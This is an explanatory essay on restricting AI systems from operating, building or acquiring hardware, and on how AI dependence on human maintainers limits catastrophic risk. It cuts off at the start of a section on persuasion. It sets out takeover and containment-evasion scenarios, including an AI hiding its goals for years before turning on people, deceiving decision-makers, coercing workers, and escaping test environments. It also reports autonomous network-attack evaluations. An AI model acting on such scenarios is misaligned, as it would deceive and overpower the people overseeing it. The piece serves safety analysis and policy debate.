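# Keeping AI Systems from Building or Acquiring Hardware, and How Much Risk This Removes

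## What a hardware restriction forbids

A hardware restriction is any rule or barrier meant to stop an AI system from operating, building or acquiring physical equipment, such as robots, laboratory instruments, vehicles, chips and computers. The system may still read, write, calculate and talk to people. Researchers have discussed related ideas for well over a decade, usually as "boxing" an AI. The restriction is appealing because a program that cannot move anything seems to need human help for every physical step of a plan. How much safety it provides depends on exactly what it forbids. The word "hardware" covers three different prohibitions, and a real job can violate one without violating the others.

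A farmer might ask an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by calling other software) for a soil-moisture sensor that reports by radio. The agent must choose parts, draw a circuit, lay out a board, have it made, program it, test the sensor and find a server to collect the readings. Under an *operating ban*, the AI may not control machines such as robots, laboratory equipment or vehicles. Under a *building ban*, it may not design, order or assemble physical equipment. Under an *acquisition ban*, it may not buy, rent or take over equipment, including the computers it runs on.

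| Step of the farmer's job | Ban that stops it |
|---|---|
| Choosing parts, drawing the circuit, laying out the board | Building |
| Ordering the board from an assembly service | Building, and also acquisition if the agent pays |
| Buying a ready-made sensor instead | Acquisition |
| Writing the sensor's own program | Building, if the program counts as part of the design; otherwise none |
| Running the test instruments on the bench | Operating |
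| Renting a server for the readings | Acquisition |
| Opening an irrigation valve when the soil is dry | Operating |

Current agents can already do much of this. *pcbGPT* (2026) describes a system for the first stage, which turns a plain-language request into a circuit schematic, looking up components and their datasheets, and stops before board layout. Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Prompt to Prototype*. They gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a written specification for a satellite-navigation antenna with its amplifier on one board. The agent simulated the antenna on a standard board material, which gave a radiation efficiency of 28%, then chose a better material that gave 78%. It also designed the amplifier, picked parts that two named distributors had in stock, and produced the files that an assembly service needs, all in about two hours. The engineer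 wrote the specification, settled trade-offs and reviewed the drawings, but never operated the design software. Every performance figure comes from simulation, and the prototype had not been made when they wrote, so nobody yet knew whether the antenna worked. A ban on building hardware would have stopped this project at the first simulation, while a ban on acquiring it would have applied only to the order for parts and assembly once the design was finished.

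The operating ban also removes the agent's contact with the real device. *DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents designing embedded boards make up incorrect details when they have no access to real hardware, and its framework lets an agent check what it has learned from datasheets against a connected device. In *LoopHIL* (2026), a single agent controls radio devices and measuring instruments on a test bench, writes the devices' programs, and can then use an energy meter to reduce their power consumption. Under an operating ban, the agent could still write those programs, but a person would have to run the bench.

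An *actuator* is a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a robot arm or the farmer's irrigation valve. *Tool access* is the set of programs, accounts and devices that an AI system may use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) explains that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to a harmful action. *Compute* is the processing power, supplied by chips, on which AI systems are trained and run, and a *fab* is a factory that makes those chips. The acquisition ban applies directly to compute, and the building ban extends to fabs because it forbids an AI to design or order chips.

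A *software-only system* acts only by sending and receiving data. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives coding assistants, trading bots and customer-service agents as examples, and says that they already influence economies and institutions. A software-only system can still break two of the three bans, because designing a chip and renting a server both require only sending and receiving data.

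### Containment and alignment

*Containment* is any measure that limits what an AI system can do to the world, whatever its goals. *Alignment* is the attempt to give the system acceptable goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes much the same distinction between "capability control" and "motivation selection". In its summary of his scheme, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) includes limits on an AI's sensors and actuators under capability control, and programming it with ethical principles under motivation selection.

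A hardware restriction can rest on alignment or containment. If the farmer gives the agent a credit card and relies on its training to make it decline purchases, the ban on acquiring hardware rests on alignment and lasts as long as the agent's dispositions do. If the farmer withholds the card, the ban also binds an agent whose goals would favour the purchase. This is containment, and the case for hardware restrictions as a safeguard against misaligned AI depends on it.

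In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) distinguish confinement from containment, which helps clarify who enforces a restriction. Confinement is a measure built into the AI system itself, such as a metal box that shields its radio emissions or code that prevents it from physically moving objects. Containment includes confinement and also measures in the outside world, such as other AI systems that restrain it. Their definition of an AI system includes the hardware the software runs on and any cameras, monitors and robot arms, so disconnecting a robot arm is confinement. If a parts seller refuses the system's order, that is containment from outside.

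Barrett and Baum's glossary defines both terms by their purpose, which is to keep the AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's phrase for enough power to dominate the world completely. A measure that only stops an agent from buying a soldering robot would not obviously qualify under this definition, which is much more demanding than the broader definition of containment given above. Their risk model also leaves out measures that the rest of society might take. This omission matters here because an acquisition ban would have to rely heavily on sellers and manufacturers. They also note that confinement does not necessarily increase safety, and cite an argument by Goertzel and Pitt that connecting an AI to the world could, in some circumstances, make it safer.

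### Hard cases

The first case is a chip that an AI designs and a person then has manufactured. Engineers have begun to hand over parts of this design work. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) advises designers of analog chips on using agents, with tasks that range from drawing a five-transistor amplifier to laying out an inverter, and warns them not to take an agent's "pass" at face value. (Tapeout is the point at which a finished design goes to the fab.) Of the three bans, only the building ban covers this case, because it forbids designing. Whether to include the word "design" in that ban is probably the most consequential choice in the whole definition. If the word were removed, none of the bans would cover the case, since a person places the order, the fab does the manufacturing, and the AI has only written a file. But including it outlaws something engineers already do, and there is no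 obvious threshold between an agent that lays out one inverter under supervision and an agent that designs the whole chip.

The acquisition ban covers a server that the agent rents. The operating ban does not, because every program runs on some computer, and a ban on operating computers would forbid AI outright. If a person rents the server and assigns it to the agent, no ban applies. Some cloud accounts add machines automatically as the workload grows, so an agent working in one can acquire compute without renting anything itself, just by giving itself more work. A serious acquisition ban would therefore need a limit on the account's compute as well as a rule about purchases.

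The operating ban applies whenever the AI sends commands to a robot, even if a customer owns it. The customer's purchase of the robot does not breach the acquisition ban, but the AI would breach it by taking over the robot without the owner's consent.

The scope of the operating ban depends on whether "control" includes writing a program in advance. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small robots out of toy-style bricks, motors and a custom printed part, to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. Each robot follows a timed sequence of motor speeds that the agent wrote beforehand, and the agent sends nothing while the robot moves. If "control" means only live commands, the operating ban doesn't cover these robots. The wider reading, which counts writing the control program as control, seems better, because otherwise an agent could avoid the ban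 by preparing almost any command in advance. But the wider reading would also bar AI from much ordinary robot programming.

An AI that owns and controls no hardware can still tell a human worker what to do. If it tells the worker to assemble equipment it designed, the ban on building covers the design. None of the three bans covers other instructions, such as to turn a valve or drive a van to an address, because the worker is a person and so doesn't count as an actuator. For the AI, though, the result is similar to using an actuator, since it sends a message and something moves.

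The same robot experiment gives some idea of how far this route can go. People built 135 of the robots by hand from build packages generated for each design, spending an estimated 240 hours on assembly, repair and testing. At first, none of 15 designs that had passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts crossed the real course. An agent then requested simple bench tests, such as tilting the course boards to measure grip and hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. The tests showed that a friction pin held 4.5 newton-millimetres, well below the value of 24.5 used in the simulator. The agent corrected the simulator using these measurements and videos of real runs. After that, 73% of the designs that passed in simulation at the two easier levels also crossed the real course. The figure rose to 93% after agents redesigned the robots that failed.

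No agent needed to operate a machine or buy a part for any of this, so bans on operating and acquiring hardware would have changed nothing. Only the building ban applies. The evidence is limited, because the robots were toy-sized and the researchers wanted them to work. Physical tests were also slow, taking hours where a software test takes seconds. Still, the people who did the physical work gave the agents much of the feedback that an operating ban is supposed to deny them.

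### Earlier proposals for boxing an AI

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle neither operates nor acquires machines, so it satisfies those two bans by design. It may still break the building ban, because it will produce a chip layout if someone asks for one.

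Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses physical containment, which John Danaher, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes as placing the AI in a container and letting it act only through a specific set of actuators, with robotic arms and similar devices removed. Even then, an AI could generate radio waves by shuffling electrons around inside its processors and use them to manipulate other devices, so the container might have to include a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks such signals. Boxing, as Bostrom describes it, also limits what the AI can learn and say. A hardware restriction drops most of these informational limits, which makes it more practical but much less secure.

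*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, raises the objection that boxing and similar methods only delay a superintelligence, and that somebody else's unconstrained AI will overtake the careful developer's. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might help people reach a more stable situation. The closest this early literature comes to a ban on building hardware may be Barrett and Baum's suggestion that people with enhanced abilities could contain an AI that improves itself through better hardware more easily than one that improves its software, because they could control its access to the equipment for making hardware.

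Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, treated containment as a condition for safe testing. They worried that testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, might itself be dangerous. They sorted containment measures from light to heavy. Keeping an off-button within reach is light, while restricting the system to multiple-choice answers is heavy because it removes much of the system's usefulness. By that measure, the weight of a hardware restriction depends on the system's job. A ban on building hardware doesn't hinder a customer-service agent, but it makes an agent that designs antennas useless.

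Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, list building new hardware among the things an advanced AI might do in pursuit of almost any goal. They also write that "containment is not a long-term solution for AI safety". They want to use it while developing systems that need no container because they learn what people value and do not resist correction. Part of their evidence is that every major sandboxing product they examined (software that walls off a program from the rest of a computer) had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Hardware restrictions share this weakness to varying degrees. An acquisition ban that depends on a locked account fails if the AI breaks into the account, but an AI cannot hack its way into a robot arm that nobody has connected to anything.

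*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* later argued that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits inherent to computing. If the argument is sound, it rules out a guarantee, but partial measures could still be useful. For example, a seller can refuse to ship a robot arm without working out what an AI system would have done with it.

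## Why an AI without hardware might be less dangerous

The main reason to expect a hardware restriction to help is that AI systems depend on people for their physical upkeep. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems run on equipment that people power, repair and replace.
2. A system that destroyed or disabled humanity before it could do this work would end itself.
3. Doing the work without people takes robots, mines, power plants and fabs.
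4. A system that lacks these therefore has a reason to keep people alive, and people keep the means to stop it.

The first three statements describe machinery, and if they are true, they are true whatever goals the AI has, even if it has none. The last depends partly on the AI's goals. A system has a reason to keep people alive only if it wants to go on running, or wants something that it can achieve only by running. People's ability to stop it doesn't depend on what it wants, but they must notice the danger and agree to act. So a hardware restriction protects people partly through containment, which works whatever the AI's goals are, and partly through deterrence, which works only on a system with something to lose.

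### What happens to the machines if people die

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, argues that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI in a society like today's. Its post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. People run the power plants that supply the AI's electricity, and those plants are full of parts that break. Its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the know-how isn't written down.

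Elad Gil, a technology investor, classifies AI risks based on AI's dependence on people for physical work. A *technology-level risk* is a disaster that humanity survives. His examples include an AI that manipulates an election, shuts down a power grid, helps design a virus that escapes from a laboratory, or gathers money and power over the internet. He considers these survivable because, in the worst case, people could switch off every computer in the world and start again. A *species-level risk* could kill everyone, and Gil thinks it requires one or two breakthroughs. One is AI that writes its own successors, so that the versions that take the most computers and energy spread at the expense of the rest. The other is robots good enough to build their own factories, which he suspects may be enough on its own. Until such robots exist, AI acts on the physical world mostly through people and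 would not survive if most of them died. He thinks that giving AI a physical form would be irreversible.

Gil probably underestimates the danger of an AI limited to software. He counts an engineered pandemic as survivable without saying why, and switching off every computer would damage hospitals, food supplies and payments so badly that governments would surely hesitate until very late. Still, his distinction identifies what a hardware restriction could plausibly achieve, which is to keep a disaster in the class that people can recover from.

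Whether an AI that killed everyone would also end itself depends on how long its equipment lasts. Its chips would only need to last until it could build a fab, and five to seven years is a long time for a system that already has some robots. Electricity is the tighter constraint, although the end of nearly all other demand would leave a lot of fuel and generating capacity for the data centres. A commenter on the AI Impacts post wrote that the AI obviously needs people for more than zero days, but that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because its author never tried to solve them from the AI's side. A system with no machines to command would still need people to move fuel, but a few thousand capable robots might reduce that dependence a good deal.

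A more difficult objection is that the AI can wait. An AI with long-term goals could behave well for fifteen years while people built the robots, then turn against those people. Critics made the same complaint about boxing in general, that it only delays the danger.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that had never run a power grid or made a chip could not be sure that it was able to, so it would have to practise before it could safely do without people. People would find it much easier to notice that an AI was making semiconductors than to work out whether it was lying about its goals. This is a good argument for a hardware restriction, because it would make such practice a detectable violation. But an AI that a company put in charge of a chip factory would get this practice openly, by doing its job. AI Impacts recognises a version of this danger and warns against asking an AI to prove that it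 could rebuild itself, for example by designing machines that copy themselves.

Some AI systems may not mind being destroyed. AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide exists among humans, but replies that an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. That seems right, but it leaves out an AI whose goal the killing itself would achieve. It also leaves out people who use AI as a weapon, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists beside loss of control as one of the two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts. A person who sets out to kill supplies the motive, and the plan doesn't depend on whether the AI survives.

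### RAND's extinction report and the reply to it

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The report's findings support the dependence argument without assuming that the AI wants to survive. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try.

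The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the three routes to nuclear use that the team considered: a government includes AI in its decision chain, an AI deceives the people in that chain, or an AI takes control without authorization.

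The team found pandemics harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. According to Scientific American, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a deliberate attack could probably kill an even larger share, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to go after them. That physical work would require human helpers or generally capable robots. By then, according to RAND as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure supporting the AI "would almost certainly shut down". The team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

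The remaining scenario was the mass release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer puts the necessary amount at a few hundred megatons, less than the world's yearly output of plastic. The RAND researchers accepted that this could make the Earth uninhabitable and called it a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

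From these cases the team drew four things that an AI would need, and concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail if any of them were missing:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection.

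Control over physical systems and survival without maintainers are the two physical requirements, and a hardware restriction is aimed at both.

RAND and AI Impacts both rely on the AI's dependence on humans. In AI Impacts' account, the AI holds back because it would not survive without them, whereas in RAND's it attacks anyway and stops working before it has finished. RAND's reasoning therefore covers an AI willing to destroy itself, which AI Impacts' reasoning has trouble with. However, billions of people may be dead by the time the power fails.

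This reasoning does not fit the gas scenario well. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet long after the AI had stopped. The Sociable lists large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective as the minimum requirements for this scenario, but not survival without maintainers. The scale of the manufacturing protects people here, because no AI could arrange it today without a great many workers.

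A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group also asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND had examined. It doubted that using pathogens would require capable robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work.

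This is a strong objection to RAND's reassuring conclusion but a weaker one to the dependence argument, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that could bomb another city the next day. An AI with no machines of its own would have to carry out its threats through computers that other people run, or through people willing to act for it, which would be difficult but not impossible.

The objection does, however, show that an AI which needs people won't necessarily leave them safe. A conqueror who needs farmers has a reason to keep them alive, but not to keep them free. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. An AI that depends on human labour has a reason to avoid causing extinction or collapse, since it would lose its workforce in either case. That dependence gives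 it no reason to avoid disempowering people, and may even give it a reason to disempower them, because people who can refuse to work threaten a system that needs their work. People would still be able to cut the power, but that only helps if they know that something is wrong and can agree on what to do.

### Self-sufficient AI

How long AI systems depend on people will depend mostly on robots and factories. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the point at which that dependence would end. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and edits Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter where the post appeared. She defines a *self-sufficient AI* as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

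To sustain themselves and grow, AI systems would first have to maintain what they have, which today would mean directing large numbers of robots to look after the power plants, the data centres and the robots themselves. They could grow at first by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, deal with their own pollution, and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says that AI systems clearly lack these abilities today.

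Her definition covers deployment as well as ability, so an AI that could run power plants doesn't count as self-sufficient if people still run them. She sees this as an advantage of the definition. A hardware restriction would limit deployment, by keeping a capable system away from the machines. Like AI Impacts, she says that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would stop running too. But she also thinks AI might plausibly take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while it still needed people for key physical tasks.

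The definition is also stricter than the dependence argument requires. An AI that turned on people would only have to keep running until it had worked out how to grow indefinitely. The danger could therefore begin some time before self-sufficiency, so a forecast of self-sufficient AI gives a late estimate of when the protection ends.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks Cotra expects all this far too soon. They compared their forecasts in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

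They disagree less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee had said that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that robots' bodies will be good enough. The human hand, he says, is full of touch sensors, moves precisely and in many directions, and can pick something up without crushing it. This is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are probably useless more because of poor AI than poor bodies. If she is right, a better AI model would make the existing robots valuable almost immediately. Clara Collier, who moderated, suggested as a compromise that a robot may not need a human sense of touch, just as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar.

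Cotra and Lee did not settle the question of robot hands. Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, and whether the obstacle was a lack of knowledge or only a lack of profit. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines slightly, for example by giving them bigger knobs.

Repair seems to be the stronger part of Lee's case. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week can't replace a worker. Once somebody builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. A more intelligent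 AI controlling the robot wouldn't stop its motors from wearing out, though it might help design better ones.

Lee's evidence from the recent past is more mixed. Six years earlier, he had visited Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed to work well, and had written that they might soon be everywhere. They still aren't, and he admits he can't say exactly why, though he suspects that engineering, maintenance and thin profit margins all played a part. If margins were the main reason, the example is weak evidence about chip factories, whose customers are desperate for more output. His other example, Waymo's self-driving taxis, supports both sides. The software took years longer than its early success suggested, which fits Cotra's view that brains are the bottleneck. But Lee's view is supported by the years the company still needs to build and license enough cars.

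*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. An AI that had killed those people would be in the same position. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before then, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

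Trial and error in a factory takes time, however fast the AI thinks. A commenter at Understanding AI argues that a million AIs running at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much sooner, but somebody would still have to build and test it. The earlier experiment with brick robots had the same limit on a small scale, since its physical tests took hours. So Cotra's second answer works best for an AI that has years to practise, but an AI that has just lost its human workforce may not have that long. Her first answer is more worrying for a hardware restriction, because companies would be handing over the knowledge on purpose.

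Robots may not be the only way to self-sufficiency. Cotra can imagine a very advanced AI directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. This possibility explains part of the difference between their forecasts, because Cotra finds it hard to give it a very low probability and nobody can extrapolate it from robot shipments. A restriction on robots alone would not cover these machines.

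### How many people the machines would still need

People could do the physical work under an AI's direction, which undermines the claim that the work requires robots. The brick-robot experiment is a small, benign example. In discussing how an AI might use a piece of research, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, speculates that a rogue AI might pay people to wear gloves fitted with touch and position sensors. They could perform tasks while the AI gave them live feedback, and the gloves would collect data on how human hands work.

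Cotra and Lee agree that AI could get by with human physical labor well before it could get by without it, but they disagree about how many people it would need. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces might be enough, then explained that she meant thousands of people alongside millions of robots in almost fully automated plants. Lee thought even this was far too low and suggested tens of millions, though he admitted he hadn't worked out a figure. He argued that the jobs that need people are scattered all over the world, so the people of one obedient town could not do them all. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there for the last 1%.

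He also argued against very small estimates of how many people an AI would need. If a civilisation of machines needed only a thousand human bodies, it could replace them with bad robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them, so it would hardly need people at all.

The number of people an AI depends on is perhaps the best single measure of how much protection that dependence gives. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. She says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. AI Impacts says that an AI might enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills, but that this is much harder than winning over a small, selected group.

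That reply assumes that the AI would have to win the workers over. Today's workers maintain power lines and mine quartz for wages, mostly without knowing which data centre the electricity or the silicon ends up in. An AI with money could leave these arrangements as they are. It would have to coerce or persuade people only if they found out what it was doing and decided to stop. The need for tens of millions of workers is therefore a good reason to expect that an AI would not wreck the economy, but a much weaker reason to expect that the workers would resist it.

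Nobody seems to know how many people AI production needs. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, from the mines to the power plants, count the people needed at each step, and track how the total shrinks. She says that if her forecast is right, specialised or general-purpose robots should take over more of these steps in the next few years. Lee would watch humanoid robots, especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person to bring the parts and fix breakdowns. In that case, people would remain essential for a long time.

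### Whether anyone would withhold the hardware

The dependence argument applies to a system that lacks robots, mines, power plants and fabs. Somebody has to prevent the system from getting them, and the businesses involved have strong reasons not to. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment will race to automate because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold them back for more than a couple of years, since the industry faces little regulation and likes new technology. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the supply chain itself.

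Lee is less sure about the motive for automating chip production. In his debate with Cotra, he asked whether replacing the workers in a fab would make it produce chips much faster and, if not, why replacing them would be so profitable. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, and new plants elsewhere struggle to find trained staff. Her answer seems persuasive for fabs, but less so for the many small suppliers further up the chain, where the reward for automating the last few jobs, which Lee expects people to keep, is modest.

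A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes how AI's dependence on people might fade. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when it can first produce anything at all there without people, however badly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills quickly, including how to operate robots. She thinks reaching the same stages in production would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and making enough actuators.

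An AI's reason to keep people alive would weaken at each of these stages. Before adequacy in production, losing everyone would eventually be fatal to the AI. At parity, the AI could survive that loss but would be much worse off. At supremacy, people would use more resources than they contributed, and Cotra thinks AI systems could by then trivially take over the world if they wanted to. A hardware restriction would not affect the research stages, because they happen in software, but it might hold production below adequacy. The systems would meanwhile go on improving, so safety would depend more and more on the restriction.

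Gil lists a ban on advanced robotics among the ways to avoid a species-level risk, but notes the economic pressure against it, since robots could perform surgery and make houses cheaper. After Lee wrote that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers, a reader of Understanding AI responded that governments might ban such robots: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". The reader would have supported the ban anyway, to protect jobs. Protecting jobs may be the argument most likely to win political support for a ban, since workers who stand to lose their living are easier to organise than people who worry about extinction.

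Of the three bans, the operating ban carries most of this burden. A company that designs robots with human engineers, buys them with its own money and then lets an AI run them has broken neither the building ban nor the acquisition ban, yet it has given the AI the physical abilities it lacked. A hostile AI might also take over machines that people operate today, since RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving one. Nearly every company would have to follow the operating ban at the same time, because a single firm with enough automated mines, plants and fabs could end the dependence for its own AI and for any other AI that took over those machines.

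## Harm a software-only system can still do

Even if every company obeyed the operating ban and no AI system controlled a robot, a mine or a fab, the systems would still have network connections. Some harms need nothing more, because most money and records are already data and much persuasion happens on screens. A hardware restriction therefore does little against theft or propaganda. Other harms require physical action, so the AI would depend on people and businesses to supply the labor or machines, and they can refuse.

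### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses simulated networks called *cyber ranges* to test whether AI models can take over a network unaided. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

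In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes. That may be a fair complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but it doesn't make the risk smaller, since it means that two companies had such a model.

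The models planned and carried out the attack themselves. AISI supplied the instruction to attack, a generous computing budget and a starting position inside the network. Nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

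AISI has since tested models on Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security that it spent five months building. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped to review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains weaknesses that its builders planted, Zero Energy has no planned way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one other run cut short by a technical fault. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Zero Energy was much harder than The Last Ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol had posted the best result in an earlier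 comparison on that range, but AISI says that Zero Energy was solved the first time anyone used it.

The result still has major limitations. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, as its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several others. The network ran automatic protection software but had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real company networks. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords.

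Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. An AI looking for money or computers could choose a clinic with no security staff over a bank with analysts on duty all night.

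Attackers recently used AI in attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In AI-assisted attacks, people normally choose the target and use a model as a tool, so these cases are weak evidence of what a model would do by itself. However, some agents left their test environments in 2026, and AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour in one of its own cyber tests.

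None of the three hardware bans applies to an AI that empties a bank account or wipes a hospital's records. The acquisition ban does apply if the AI takes over the hospital's computers, perhaps to copy itself onto them. But a rule won't stop a system that is already breaking into computers, though good security might.

The leading AI companies also cannot enforce a restriction on other developers' models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and give it any tools. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in 2025, and The Decoder reports that the gap has shrunk to four or five months. The gap is wider on cyber ranges. On one of them, The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which never finished it.

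### Persuasion

An AI that cannot act physically might persuade people to act for it, or to leave it alone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders. Across four preregistered experiments and 18,978 conversations, the models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people.

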